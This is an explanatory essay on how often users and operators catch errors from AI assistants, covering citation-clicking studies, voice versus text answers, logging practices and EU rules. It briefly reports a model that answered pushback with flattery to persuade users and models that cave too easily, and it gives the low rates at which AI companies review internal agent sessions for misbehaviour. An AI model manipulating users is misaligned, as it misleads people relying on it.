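| Ding and colleagues | Rating answers to their own questions | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers; 42% of people at least once |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging accuracy | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, less elsewhere |
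| Kim and colleagues | Answering hard questions | Clicking a source | 26% of responses with sources; 39% of people at least once |
| Reeves (Ipsos survey) | Saying what they would do | Clicking at least one media link | 26% to 37% of people |

None of these studies had participants with much to lose, so the argument that people look harder when the stakes are high remains untested.

### Asking the assistant instead

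Users can also question an answer in the chat, for example by typing "are you sure?". Biswas and Lin found that chatbots invoke outside authority far more often than they give a web address. They also found that in 28.7% of exchanges about a checkable claim or recommendation, the user's next message visibly checked or challenged the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation, disputing it, or offering a correction.

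That is a lot more scrutiny than 1% of visits, but the two figures describe different populations. Biswas and Lin could count only users who wrote back, in conversations that people had chosen to share or donate. Their data leaves out anyone who read an answer and left, and someone who opened a link without mentioning it in their reply may count as having accepted the answer. Links are also missing from the released records. Perplexity is built around citations, yet 39.8% of its answers that used citation-like wording had no source left in the data.

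Asking the assistant a follow-up question also relies on the system that made the mistake. In Kim's video-call sessions, participants repeated their tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in three of 47 cases. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors and logged what they did. Among the people who let the most errors through, a typical pattern was to hesitate, ask the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accept the false claim. Callers on a voice line can still ask follow-up questions without seeing links, but this form of checking doesn't seem to work very well.

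### When the link does not support the claim

Opening a link helps a reader only if the source is useful. Audits disagree about how often it is, partly because they count different things. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2025) found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These figures are compatible because, if 30% of statements lack support and the failures are independent, an answer with five statements has only a 17% chance of being fully supported.

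Other audits report lower error rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get cited, reports that Xu and colleagues classed about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers tools that search the web and write long reports, and gives citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

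Biomedical questions look harder. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three models working as research agents produced 4,649 citations to real papers. Only 37.4% of those papers fully supported the claim, and another 46.7% partly supported it. The other 15.9% were the wrong paper, though a second judging model put that share at 10.6%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also warns that checking a claim against only the opening of a cited passage inflates the share of claims judged unsupported severalfold. Many of the audited models have since been replaced, so the exact percentages will not hold for current products.

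A link to a page that doesn't support the claim is a nuisance when the claim is true, but it can help the reader catch a false one. A page that contains the same error, like the airline's outdated refund page, doesn't help. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. More than 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or failing to find relevant content. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always extracted the right answer. If errors in other products are similar, readers who open the cited page will often find that it supports the mistake.

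The cited page may also be unreliable itself. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims on subjects prone to misinformation. Among the cited sources with a credibility rating, the share rated credible ranged from 71.4% for GPT-5 to 86.3% for Perplexity.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims rested on search results that the system had retrieved but not cited. Only the operator can trace those claims to their sources, even in a text chat with links. Research on the inner workings of one model helps explain how this can happen. Van Dort and Heuss (2026; also described in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*) found that the model's decision to attach a citation is separable from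 whether the statement came from the cited passage.

Training in checking sources helps users only to a limited extent. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) observed 16 academic researchers using chatbots for their own work. Checking references is part of their job, but they still struggled with unclear sourcing and with answers that did not match the sources. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they referred to in the text, so users had to work out what the extra ones were for. None of the participants using Gemini tried its double-check feature.

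### Do links make wrong answers more convincing?

Showing links could do harm if people find them reassuring but rarely open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, with or without references, and asked how much they trusted the answers. References raised trust, and broken or made-up references raised it just as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education.

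Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, even when the citations were picked at random from other people's questions, though random citations raised it less than valid ones. Participants could tell the two kinds apart only by hovering over a citation number, so the difference, if it isn't chance, must have come from the minority who did. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. People who check do seem to notice a web address unrelated to their question. An invented address on the right subject would be harder to spot, which may be why Li and Aral found no difference.

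People comparing answers side by side show a similar split. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collects users' votes between pairs of answers from AI search tools, irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (0.27 against 0.29 in the statistical model of the votes). Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations in total and marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list, which they could see without opening any sources. Readers may be better at noticing bad sourcing when they know the field or when the evidence is already in front of them.

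Unlike experiments in which links reassured people, He and Liu's found no overall rise in perceived credibility in any of four layouts that showed sources, compared with showing none. With fewer than 100 people per layout, they could have missed a modest effect.

More trust also doesn't necessarily mean more overreliance. Li and Aral measured trust in real AI Overviews, many of which may have been accurate, so participants reassured by a fake link were not necessarily believing anything false. Kim's experiment tested overreliance more directly. When Theta was wrong, people who saw sources were more confident in their answers than people who saw a bare answer (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale), but fewer of them accepted the wrong answer. The benefit of genuine sources therefore outweighed the reassurance, but this might not hold for fake or irrelevant sources, which would still reassure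 people but help less when clicked.

### Could a few checkers protect everyone?

Someone who holds the user view can accept most of this and still argue that not everyone needs to check. If one customer in a hundred opens the refund page, finds the mistake and tells the airline, the other 99 benefit.

Scrutiny does seem to be concentrated in this way. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to checkable claims. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing tasks (5.2%), so an error in a subject that attracts few sceptics may last longer. Users also express most of this scepticism to the assistant, which does not help the next customer unless the operator reads the conversation.

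Reporting is the weak point, and none of these studies measured it. Suppose, for illustration, that users open a source 1% of the time, as Pew found, recognise the error in half of those cases, and report a tenth of the errors they recognise. Each wrong answer then has a 0.05% chance of being reported, so the assistant would give it 2,000 times on average before the first report. An error given to 5,000 customers has about a 92% chance of being reported at least once, but one given to 500 has only a 22% chance, and a fabrication that occurs once will almost certainly go unreported. The airline's log reviews did five times better, at 0.25% per answer.

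Operators could pass warnings from earlier users directly to later ones. Li and Aral showed some participants the percentage of earlier users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. Low percentages reduced trust and high ones raised it, even though the researchers had assigned them at random, without regard to accuracy. Such warnings would protect later users only if earlier users had checked the answers.

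When an operator removes source links, the average user loses little because they weren't clicking them. The people who lose most are the few who would have clicked, and anyone their error reports would have protected.

### An experiment that would settle it

Most of the uncertainty remains because laboratory studies use low-stakes tasks and field studies record clicks but not outcomes. An operator could address this by randomly showing or withholding links in a live product where mistakes cost users money, such as one that answers questions about refund claims. The operator would not need to plant errors, because independent reviewers could identify the wrong answers afterwards. It could then compare how many customers in each group acted on the right refund deadline after being given a wrong one, and how many reported the mistake. It could also prompt a random half of the customers with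 links to open them, to separate the effect of clicking from differences between people who click and people who don't.

The experiment would have to be large. If 1% of customers caught a wrong answer without links and 1.5% caught one with them, detecting the difference reliably would take about 7,700 wrong answers in each group, or roughly 260,000 answers per group at an error rate of 3%. Only an operator has that much traffic. If an operator ran the test and found a difference that grew with the amount of money at stake, the case for the user view would be considerably stronger.

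## What users can still catch when no sources are shown

A user who gets no links can still compare an answer with what they already know, or notice something odd in the answer. Both are harder when the answer is spoken than when it is written.

### Judging an answer by ear

The best comparison of listening and reading is *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020). The researchers hired 75 online workers for each of seven conditions and gave every worker 40 questions that people had put to Google, each with an answer from a system that looked things up in Wikipedia. Workers accepted or rejected each answer, gaining 15 cents for accepting a right one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The researchers chose questions on which the system was right half the time, so guessing would sort about 50% of the answers correctly.

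| What workers got | Sorted correctly when heard | Sorted correctly when read |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | — |
| Answer and confidence score | 68.1% | — |
| The same, plus one evidence sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus a condensed summary of the evidence | 71.3% | — |
| The same, plus the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Listeners who heard only the answer did little better than guessing. Hearing a confidence score, such as "I am 37 percent confident", helped a good deal. The researchers had calibrated these scores so that answers given with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. An evidence sentence, given with the title of the Wikipedia article, added another 7.5 points.

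More than half of that last gain came from listeners accepting more right answers. When they heard the sentence as well as the confidence score, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 40% to 34%. The accuracy figures imply that their acceptance of right answers rose from about 76% to 85%. So listeners still accepted a third of the wrong answers in the best spoken condition, with money at stake and half of the answers wrong.

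An evidence sentence took about 15 seconds to hear and worked as well spoken as written. The passage took 30 to 40 seconds and did seven points worse when heard than when read. Listeners have to take everything in order and remember it, because they can't skim for the relevant line and go back to it as readers can. Nearly 65% of listeners found the passage too long, but more than 85% of readers found the same text the right length. The condensed summary did worse than the single sentence even though both took about 15 seconds, perhaps because the summary contained more information.

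Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) add that sighted people spend more effort on listening than most people with visual impairments do, which leaves them less for critical thinking. But people can recall longer strings of digits by ear than by eye, according to research that Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) review in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*. So a caller will probably remember "ninety" but have more trouble comparing it with a condition the assistant mentioned half a minute earlier.

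Plausible evidence caused 60% to 65% of the mistakes that González and colleagues analysed. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and cited a sentence about his birth and religious order. Many workers accepted the answer because the sentence was about a saint, though it had nothing to do with adoption. Another 30% to 35% came from evidence that repeated the wording of the question. Listeners accepted the system's claim that baseball's National League has 30 teams, even though the evidence read to them was that 30 teams play in two leagues, "with 15 teams in each league".

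These results are partly out of date. The 2020 system copied answers of a few words from Wikipedia, whereas a current assistant composes whole replies, holds a conversation, and is wrong far less than half the time. Rarer errors probably make listeners less watchful. González and colleagues also had no condition in which people read an answer without evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse listeners do than readers when neither gets any evidence.

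### Newer experiments

No later experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with a current assistant. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) compared voice and text only in a simulation, without human listeners. In the closest studies with people, participants judged how credible an answer seemed, not whether to accept it.

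*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants read general-knowledge texts on an encyclopedia page, watched a chatbot type them out, or heard them from a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. In both experiments, people distinguished accurate from inaccurate texts less well when they listened to the voice assistant than when they read the encyclopedia page. Chatbot users did significantly better than listeners in the first experiment but not in the second, so part of the problem may be the conversational style rather than the sound. Listeners reported about as much mental effort as readers did, which suggests they don't know they are missing more errors.

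In *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (2024), Gaiser and Utz gave 399 people in Germany six answers, either as search results or in the voice of a smart speaker. Some answers were false, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. On a seven-point credibility scale, people rated false answers 0.63 points lower than true ones when they read them and 0.31 points lower when they heard them. In a repeat with 398 people, the differences were 0.60 and 0.38. Utz suggests that people in a conversation assume what they hear is true, and that inconsistencies are easier to find in text they can reread. It is hard to translate a third of a point into a number of callers who miss a deadline, but the direction of the effect agrees with Anderl's results.

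Gurney and colleagues, however, found that people were more suspicious of missing information in a conversation than in a table. Participants who learned about a restaurant through a conversation rated it lower, and were more likely to remember that its hygiene grade was missing, than those who saw a table. The effect held for recorded conversations with Google Assistant. A caller might therefore notice if the assistant didn't answer the question about the refund deadline, but an invented deadline would leave no gap to notice.

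Assistants could also describe the weaknesses of their answers aloud. Łajewska and colleagues attached extras to written answers, including a confidence score and a warning about limitations, both of which would be easy to speak. Workers found answers more useful with accurate extras than with faulty ones. They noticed when a confidence score didn't fit their own impression of the answer, but they missed irrelevant warnings that the researchers had meant to be easy to spot, such as one about outdated sources when the real difficulty was that the topic was controversial. Some workers praised faulty extras for encouraging critical thinking. The extras did not change how correct or factual workers thought the answers were, whether the extras were accurate or faulty.

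That seems to conflict with González's experiment, in which listeners gained 11 points from a confidence score. But González's workers had to make decisions and lost money on bad ones, while Łajewska's workers only gave ratings. Hearing a confidence score may well help people who are about to act, if the score is accurate.

### Who knows enough to recognise the error

Most of these experiments used general-knowledge questions, and a listener may have little to check those answers against. But many real errors concern things the user knows better than the operator does. Without seeing a source, a traveller can spot a mistake about which flight they booked, and a patient can spot one about what they told the doctor.

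Users can catch other errors only by checking the answer against a source they find elsewhere. A caller with a few minutes can look up the refund deadline in the airline's published conditions. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), five of 15 people who asked chatbots about their health compared the answers with familiar sites such as Mayo Clinic.

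Some errors are impossible for users to catch. If an airline's assistant tells a caller about a "goodwill extension" that doesn't exist, the caller can search the airline's website and find nothing, but that proves little because companies have internal rules they don't publish. Being sure that a policy doesn't exist requires the complete set of policies. Users also have to rely on the operator to find out whether the system looked anything up before it answered.

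Blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings have long experience with spoken answers, and they seem to check those answers more often when they can do so by touch. In *Say It My Way* (2026), some participants checked where an object was by moving towards it and touching it. They less often checked text the system read out, and one trusted it to read packaging because "the app would not invent information". *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) lists the usual ways of checking a spoken answer, all of which depend on something outside the answer: testing the system on something familiar, using another sense, asking a sighted person, or running a second device.

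When people have nothing to compare an answer with, they tend to judge whether it sounds right. The 192 people in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often verified answers that mattered to them but usually accepted everyday ones, and relied on intuition when they couldn't check. Intuition does little to catch a plausible error. When Kim and colleagues gave people bare written answers to hard questions, they spent less time on wrong answers (0.89 minutes) than on right ones (1.05 minutes).

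### When an error comes to light

The time at which a user discovers an error depends on what they know and on what the error leads them to do. Some typical cases:

| | Noticed at once | Noticed only later | Possibly never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice line | The assistant names the wrong flight | The airline refuses a claim made on day 60 | The caller hears "14 days" and gives up a valid claim |
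| Agent | The confirmation shows the wrong passenger | The refund doesn't arrive | The agent overlooks a cheaper flight |
| Summary | A patient's notes list a symptom they never mentioned | Another doctor acts on the wrong dose | "May" has become "is" |

On the voice line, callers discover errors that are too generous more often than errors that are too strict. Suppose 100 people call on day 20 about a refund they can claim until day 30. If the assistant tells them they have 90 days, the airline will refuse those who wait past day 30, and they will learn that something was wrong. If it tells them the limit is 14 days and they believe it, all 100 will give up a valid claim without ever being refused. An airline that relies on complaints would hear about the first error but not the second, although the second may have cost its customers more.

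A refusal also doesn't tell customers where the mistake came from. They may think they misheard, just as blind users of image-description tools often blame their own photograph for a wrong description. They may also forget that the deadline came from an AI. *When Hallucinations Travel* covers two experiments on how false claims from an AI become hard to separate from their source. Participants chose between medications after reading standard information and an AI's reply, and more severe fabrications changed how they understood a risk.

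An **agent** turns the user's words into actions, so users can recognise errors in anything they specified themselves. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a speech model that chose the right kind of action but replaced "rap" with "rock". Anybody who asked for rap will notice when the music starts. A user can catch a similar error in a travel date before the trip only if the confirmation repeats the date. Reading back the user's own details is therefore an easy safeguard, but it can't expose a mistake about the airline's rules. A user who sees the right name, flight and date may conclude that the agent got everything right.

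Agents also make choices that users never see. If an agent misreads a search result and books a flight for $400 when one was available for $300, the user gets a valid ticket and sees no reason to complain.

Catching errors in a **summary** depends on knowing the original. A patient can spot an invented symptom in the notes of their own consultation, but a specialist who reads the notes a week later can't. Meeting notes have the same weakness, because the people who need them most missed the meeting. If the operator has deleted the audio, those people can only check the notes by asking someone who was there.

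Changes of emphasis are harder to catch than invented facts. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is about language models that make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them. In the study, 129 people saw human-written scientific findings alongside rewritten versions and judged which sounded more confident. But someone who reads only "the drug reduces pain" can't tell that the original was "the drug may reduce pain".

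### What the remedies restore

**Naming the source aloud** is the simplest remedy, but on its own it seems to do little. In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, listeners rated the credibility of answers with no source at 5.79 on average, compared with 5.80 for answers that named a reputable source and 5.40 for answers that named a less reputable one. Hearing the source can therefore warn people about a bad website, but callers would be no warier of an answer that left out "according to our refund conditions." A model can also invent that phrase as easily as it can invent the deadline.

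González's results better support reading out one sentence of the source. The operator's software would have to copy that sentence directly from the retrieved page, because a model that wrote the sentence itself could invent it too. Even a genuine sentence would not help users catch the error from the airline's outdated page, which does give 90 days.

**Telling people that they are listening to an AI** may not make them more careful. In a small study, *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played the same AI-generated podcast to 60 people. Those who knew it was AI-generated felt less need to check the facts.

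Sending links to a caller's phone gives them roughly the same chance to check sources as a text-chat user, but most people don't check. A caller may also be driving or cooking, and has to remember the question when they open the message later.

Broken or irrelevant links are one clue that takes little effort to notice. They led some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), who were answering medical questions, to realise that a chatbot had made something up. But links can also reassure people who don't open them, perhaps because they take the presence of sources as a sign that the system has looked things up, as several people in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) did. More detailed evidence may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a tool that matched each claim in an answer to its evidence in scholarly papers. They trusted the model less than they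 did with an ordinary interface, but didn't rely on it significantly less.

**A transcript**, like the one GPT-Live shows in the chat, lets callers reread the answer. They can find contradictions, look up an exact phrase, and show the airline what its assistant told them. It would probably help most with long answers, since González's listeners lost seven points on long passages. But callers can't tell from a transcript whether the goodwill extension exists. Adding text also doesn't cancel the effect of a voice. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), the 2,165 participants rated information as more accurate when they got it in speech and text together than in text alone.

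#### Asking the assistant for its source

Callers can also ask "Where does it say that?", but they can't tell by listening how the system produced its reply. It may read out the passage it originally retrieved, which is evidence for the answer. It may run a new search and find a page that supports the answer but played no part in producing it. Or the model may generate a plausible reference, and because its earlier "ninety days" is now part of the conversation, it will probably produce one that fits that number.

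A caller who objects "But my booking email says 30" gives the system information it may not have had, while asking "Are you sure?" adds no information and leaves the system to judge its own claim.

An assistant's reaction to a challenge is weak evidence of whether its answer was right. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), a Harvard study found that when consultants pushed back on answers they believed were wrong, the model tried harder to persuade them, using flattery among other techniques. Models can also give in too easily. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a paper on audio models, reports that this tendency got significantly worse when the user's follow-up was spoken instead of written.

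If a model sometimes keeps wrong answers and sometimes retracts right ones when challenged, a caller learns little from whether it keeps or retracts an answer. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the model retracts 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones when challenged. Out of 1,000 challenged answers, it would retract 30 wrong ones and 285 right ones. A retraction would therefore raise the chance that the original answer was wrong from 5% to only about 10%.

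Relying on this kind of check may also weaken users' own judgement, which they need more when there are no links. MIT News cites a report on research in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it. Asking for a source would be much more useful if the operator's software fetched the logged passage and quoted it word for word.

### Measuring what each remedy restores

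To compare the remedies, researchers could give people a simulated travel account with real money and have them manage bookings over several weeks with an assistant's help. They would randomly assign participants to seven groups. One group would use a voice assistant with no remedy, and five would use the same assistant with one remedy each: a source name, a sentence of evidence, links sent to the phone, a transcript, or the logged passage on request. The last group would use a text chat with links.

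Each participant would ask roughly 60 questions and get three wrong answers: one about their own booking, one about a published rule, and one about a policy that doesn't exist. This 5% error rate would be closer to ordinary use than González's 50%, which kept people on their guard. The researchers would record whether participants acted on the wrong answers, whether they reported them, and how many right answers they rejected. Because the researchers would know which answers were wrong, they could also count the errors that participants never discovered. Afterwards, they would explain the planted errors and refund any losses.

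If C is the share of wrong answers that a group catches, the share of the lost protection that a remedy restores is:

(C with the remedy − C with bare voice) / (C with text chat − C with bare voice)

For example, if callers with only a voice line caught 4% of errors, callers with a transcript 7%, and text-chat users 10%, the transcript would close half the gap between voice and text chat. A remedy could score above 100% if it helped callers catch more errors than text-chat users do. A spoken sentence giving the evidence might do this, since it is harder to ignore than a link.

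The researchers would need about 430 people per group, or roughly 3,000 in total, to detect a rise from 5% to 10% for one type of error with 80% power. They would need somewhat more to allow for the number of comparisons. They should calculate the score separately for each type of error, because a transcript might help users catch mistakes about bookings but not invented policies. If no remedy helped users catch invented policies, people who can open the operator's records would have to catch them.

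## What operators record and how soon anyone reads it

Someone with access to an airline's records can often tell whether it has a "goodwill extension", which a caller can't do. But the log has to contain the evidence needed to check the answer. Someone also has to read it while the answer still matters, and operators appear to be much better at storing logs than at reading them.

### What a log of one call should contain

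In the refund call, the airline's conditions allow 30 days and the caller hears "ninety". To work out what happened, a reviewer would want most of the following:

| Record | What it holds for this call | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's audio | The question as the caller asked it | Whether the system misheard |
| Transcript | The question as the system understood it | Why it searched for what it did |
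| Tool calls | The search query and what came back, even if that was nothing | Whether the system looked anything up |
| Retrieved passage | The refund conditions as they stood at that moment | Whether "90" came from a page or from nowhere |
| Model version | The models, their settings and the airline's instructions to them | Whether a later update has removed the cause |
| Spoken answer | The sound of "ninety days" | What the caller actually heard |

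Losing the spoken answer does the most damage. In a system like GPT-Live, the voice model can misstate a correct result from the second model, and a log that ends with the second model's text won't contain that error. A transcript of the reply can show the error only if software made it from the audio sent to the user.

Without the retrieved passage, a reviewer who knows the refund conditions can still see that 90 is wrong, but can't tell whether the assistant invented the number or copied it from an outdated page. The goodwill extension is harder to check because it might be an obscure internal rule. The passage would show whether the assistant had found such a rule or made one up. Without it, only somebody who knows all of the airline's policies could recognise the fabrication. Saving a link isn't enough, because the page behind it can change.

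Operators should also log searches that return nothing. If the software stores only successful retrievals, a missing passage could mean that the search found nothing, that the assistant never searched, or that the logging failed.

Recording the model version helps engineers repeat a call, but a repeat is a poor substitute for a record of the original call because a model can give different answers to the same question. An assistant that outputs "thirty" on Tuesday may have output "ninety" on Monday.

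### Two records with a piece missing

Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, turns recordings into text and sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) describes a transcript that mentions a non-existent medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics". It also cites a study that found 187 fabrications in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, roughly one in 70. The study's researchers could count the fabrications because they had the recordings.

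The company Nabla built a tool on Whisper to transcribe and summarise medical consultations. By October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. The tool erased the original audio for what Nabla's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

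Nabla had adapted its version to medical language, so the rate of one in 70 may not apply to those visits. Nobody can measure the real rate for visits whose audio is gone, because the transcript is the earliest surviving record of what was said. A reviewer who compares a doctor's summary with the transcript could find "hyperactivated antibiotics" in both and conclude that the summary is accurate.

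As a safeguard, Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note. A doctor who was in the room an hour ago is a good judge of what the patient said, perhaps better than any later reviewer. But the doctor's memory fades, and Burke and Schellmann report that Nabla said the requirement could change. Privacy is a good reason not to keep recordings of consultations forever, but keeping them for a few weeks would at least let someone check a sample.

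Axon, which sells body cameras to police forces, built Draft One to write police reports from the cameras' audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of it in July 2025. An officer would edit the model's draft, sign a statement that they had reviewed it, and paste it into the official report. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said at a public event that this was "by design", adding that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches".

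Suppose the final report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, but nobody on the recording mentions one. The officer may have seen the gesture and added it. Or, because Draft One doesn't process the video, the model may have inferred it from the dialogue. The footage might show whether the gesture happened, but without the draft there is no record of whether the officer or the model added it to the report.

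Draft One's audit log recorded little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Some departments couldn't list which reports had used it. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. Axon was tracking which reports used Draft One, and it exported the list for a Colorado police department that couldn't produce one itself.

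California then passed a law requiring police agencies to keep the first AI-written draft for as long as they keep the official report. Under the law, *Penal Code section 13663*, they must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage went into the draft. The governor signed the bill on 10 October 2025, Police1 reported, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. EFF pointed out that departments could not comply using Draft One as it stood unless officers saved the drafts themselves.

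Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a retention option that the company announced for December 2025. The option is off by default. When turned on, it saves the model's original draft, which can be compared with the signed report, but none of the officer's later edits.

Before Draft One writes anything, the officer can type or dictate extra details, and an agency can let officers generate a draft from these without a recording. According to Axon, the system doesn't store this text, although the audit trail notes that the officer provided some. If the threatening gesture appears in the saved draft but not in the audio, a reviewer still can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it. California's law requires the audit trail to identify the footage but doesn't mention the officer's notes, and it doesn't require anyone to compare the drafts with the reports.

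### How much anyone reads

Most companies that run AI agents now keep logs, but far fewer routinely examine them. In November and December 2025, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people who work on or with agents. Among those with agents in production, 94% had some way of recording what their systems did ("observability"), and 71.5% could trace individual steps and tool calls. Only 44.8% evaluated live traffic, and 22.8% ran no evaluations.

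LangChain sells software for both jobs, and 63% of the respondents worked in technology, so the figures for ordinary companies may well be lower. A company also counts as evaluating live traffic whether it examines every session or one in 10,000.

Another survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), found that 74% of 31 deployed agent systems relied on people to check outputs and 52% used another model as a judge. But those people include end users, and experts who approve an agent's suggestion before it takes effect, and neither group is reading logs. Some teams interviewed for the study sent low-confidence answers to experts and randomly sampled "some percentages" of the high-confidence ones. The study doesn't report those percentages, which matter because an assistant that invents a refund deadline may do so with high confidence.

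The study also describes an insurance agent whose developers learned about mistakes only when their consequences appeared later, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of the decisions AI agents make. This is believable for agents that wait for a person's approval, but on a phone line with 10,000 calls a day, people would have to check nearly 7,000 of them.

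The most specific numbers concern agents that AI companies use internally. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, worked them out from what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic's staff read about 50 sessions a week from the company's most-used internal platform, out of an estimated 50 million to 100 million, which is at most one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated review at OpenAI happens within about 30 minutes of a session's end, and that human review at Anthropic almost always happens within a week.

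These shares are less alarming than they look, because software had already flagged the sessions as suspicious. They are also a weak guide to customer service, because the reviewers were looking for agents that misbehave, and an invented refund deadline wouldn't necessarily count as misbehaviour. A random sample of one call in a million would be useless to an airline that handles 10,000 calls a day, because it would read only one call every 100 days.

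No airline, bank or telephone company appears to publish what share of its AI assistant's calls anyone reads, or how soon. Three older kinds of monitoring give some idea of what to expect, though none measures AI review.

The closest comparison is quality control in call centres, where supervisors traditionally listen to a handful of each employee's recorded calls every month. If an employee takes 1,000 calls in a month and the supervisor scores five, the supervisor has checked 0.5% of them. This works fairly well for judging whether employees are polite and follow the script, since those habits show up in most of their calls, but it is poorly suited to finding a problem that occurs once in 1,000 calls.

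Hospitals log who opens each patient's record so that they can catch staff and outsiders who look without a valid reason. At Memorial Healthcare System in Florida, somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. The US Department of Health and Human Services found that Memorial had failed to review its activity logs regularly, although it had identified the problem in its own risk assessments for years. Memorial settled the case in 2017 for $5.5 million.

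Computer security offers a more hopeful comparison. The security firm Mandiant reports each year how long intruders were in its clients' networks before anyone noticed. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. So organisations can notice what is in their logs much faster when they spend heavily on it. But the median covers only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, and some intruders reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, while a wrong refund deadline is less likely to draw attention.

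### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but they don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing but would not normally include an airline's refund line. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

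Once the rules apply, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* page describes these as events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the database searched and the input that produced a match. For other systems, the Act doesn't list the retrieved passage or the final answer among the required contents, so a log might satisfy the article and still be useless for finding fabrications.

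According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The system's supplier has the same duty under Article 19 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If the airline holds the retrieval record and its supplier holds the speech, each must keep its own part.

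The Act also requires monitoring, but sets no interval for it. Suppliers must have a plan for monitoring their systems after release, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe. The template might include how often to look at logs. The duty to report serious incidents doesn't set an interval either, because it begins only once somebody has identified an incident. Lawmakers did set a time limit elsewhere in the same article, which gives police 48 hours to request authorisation for certain biometric searches.

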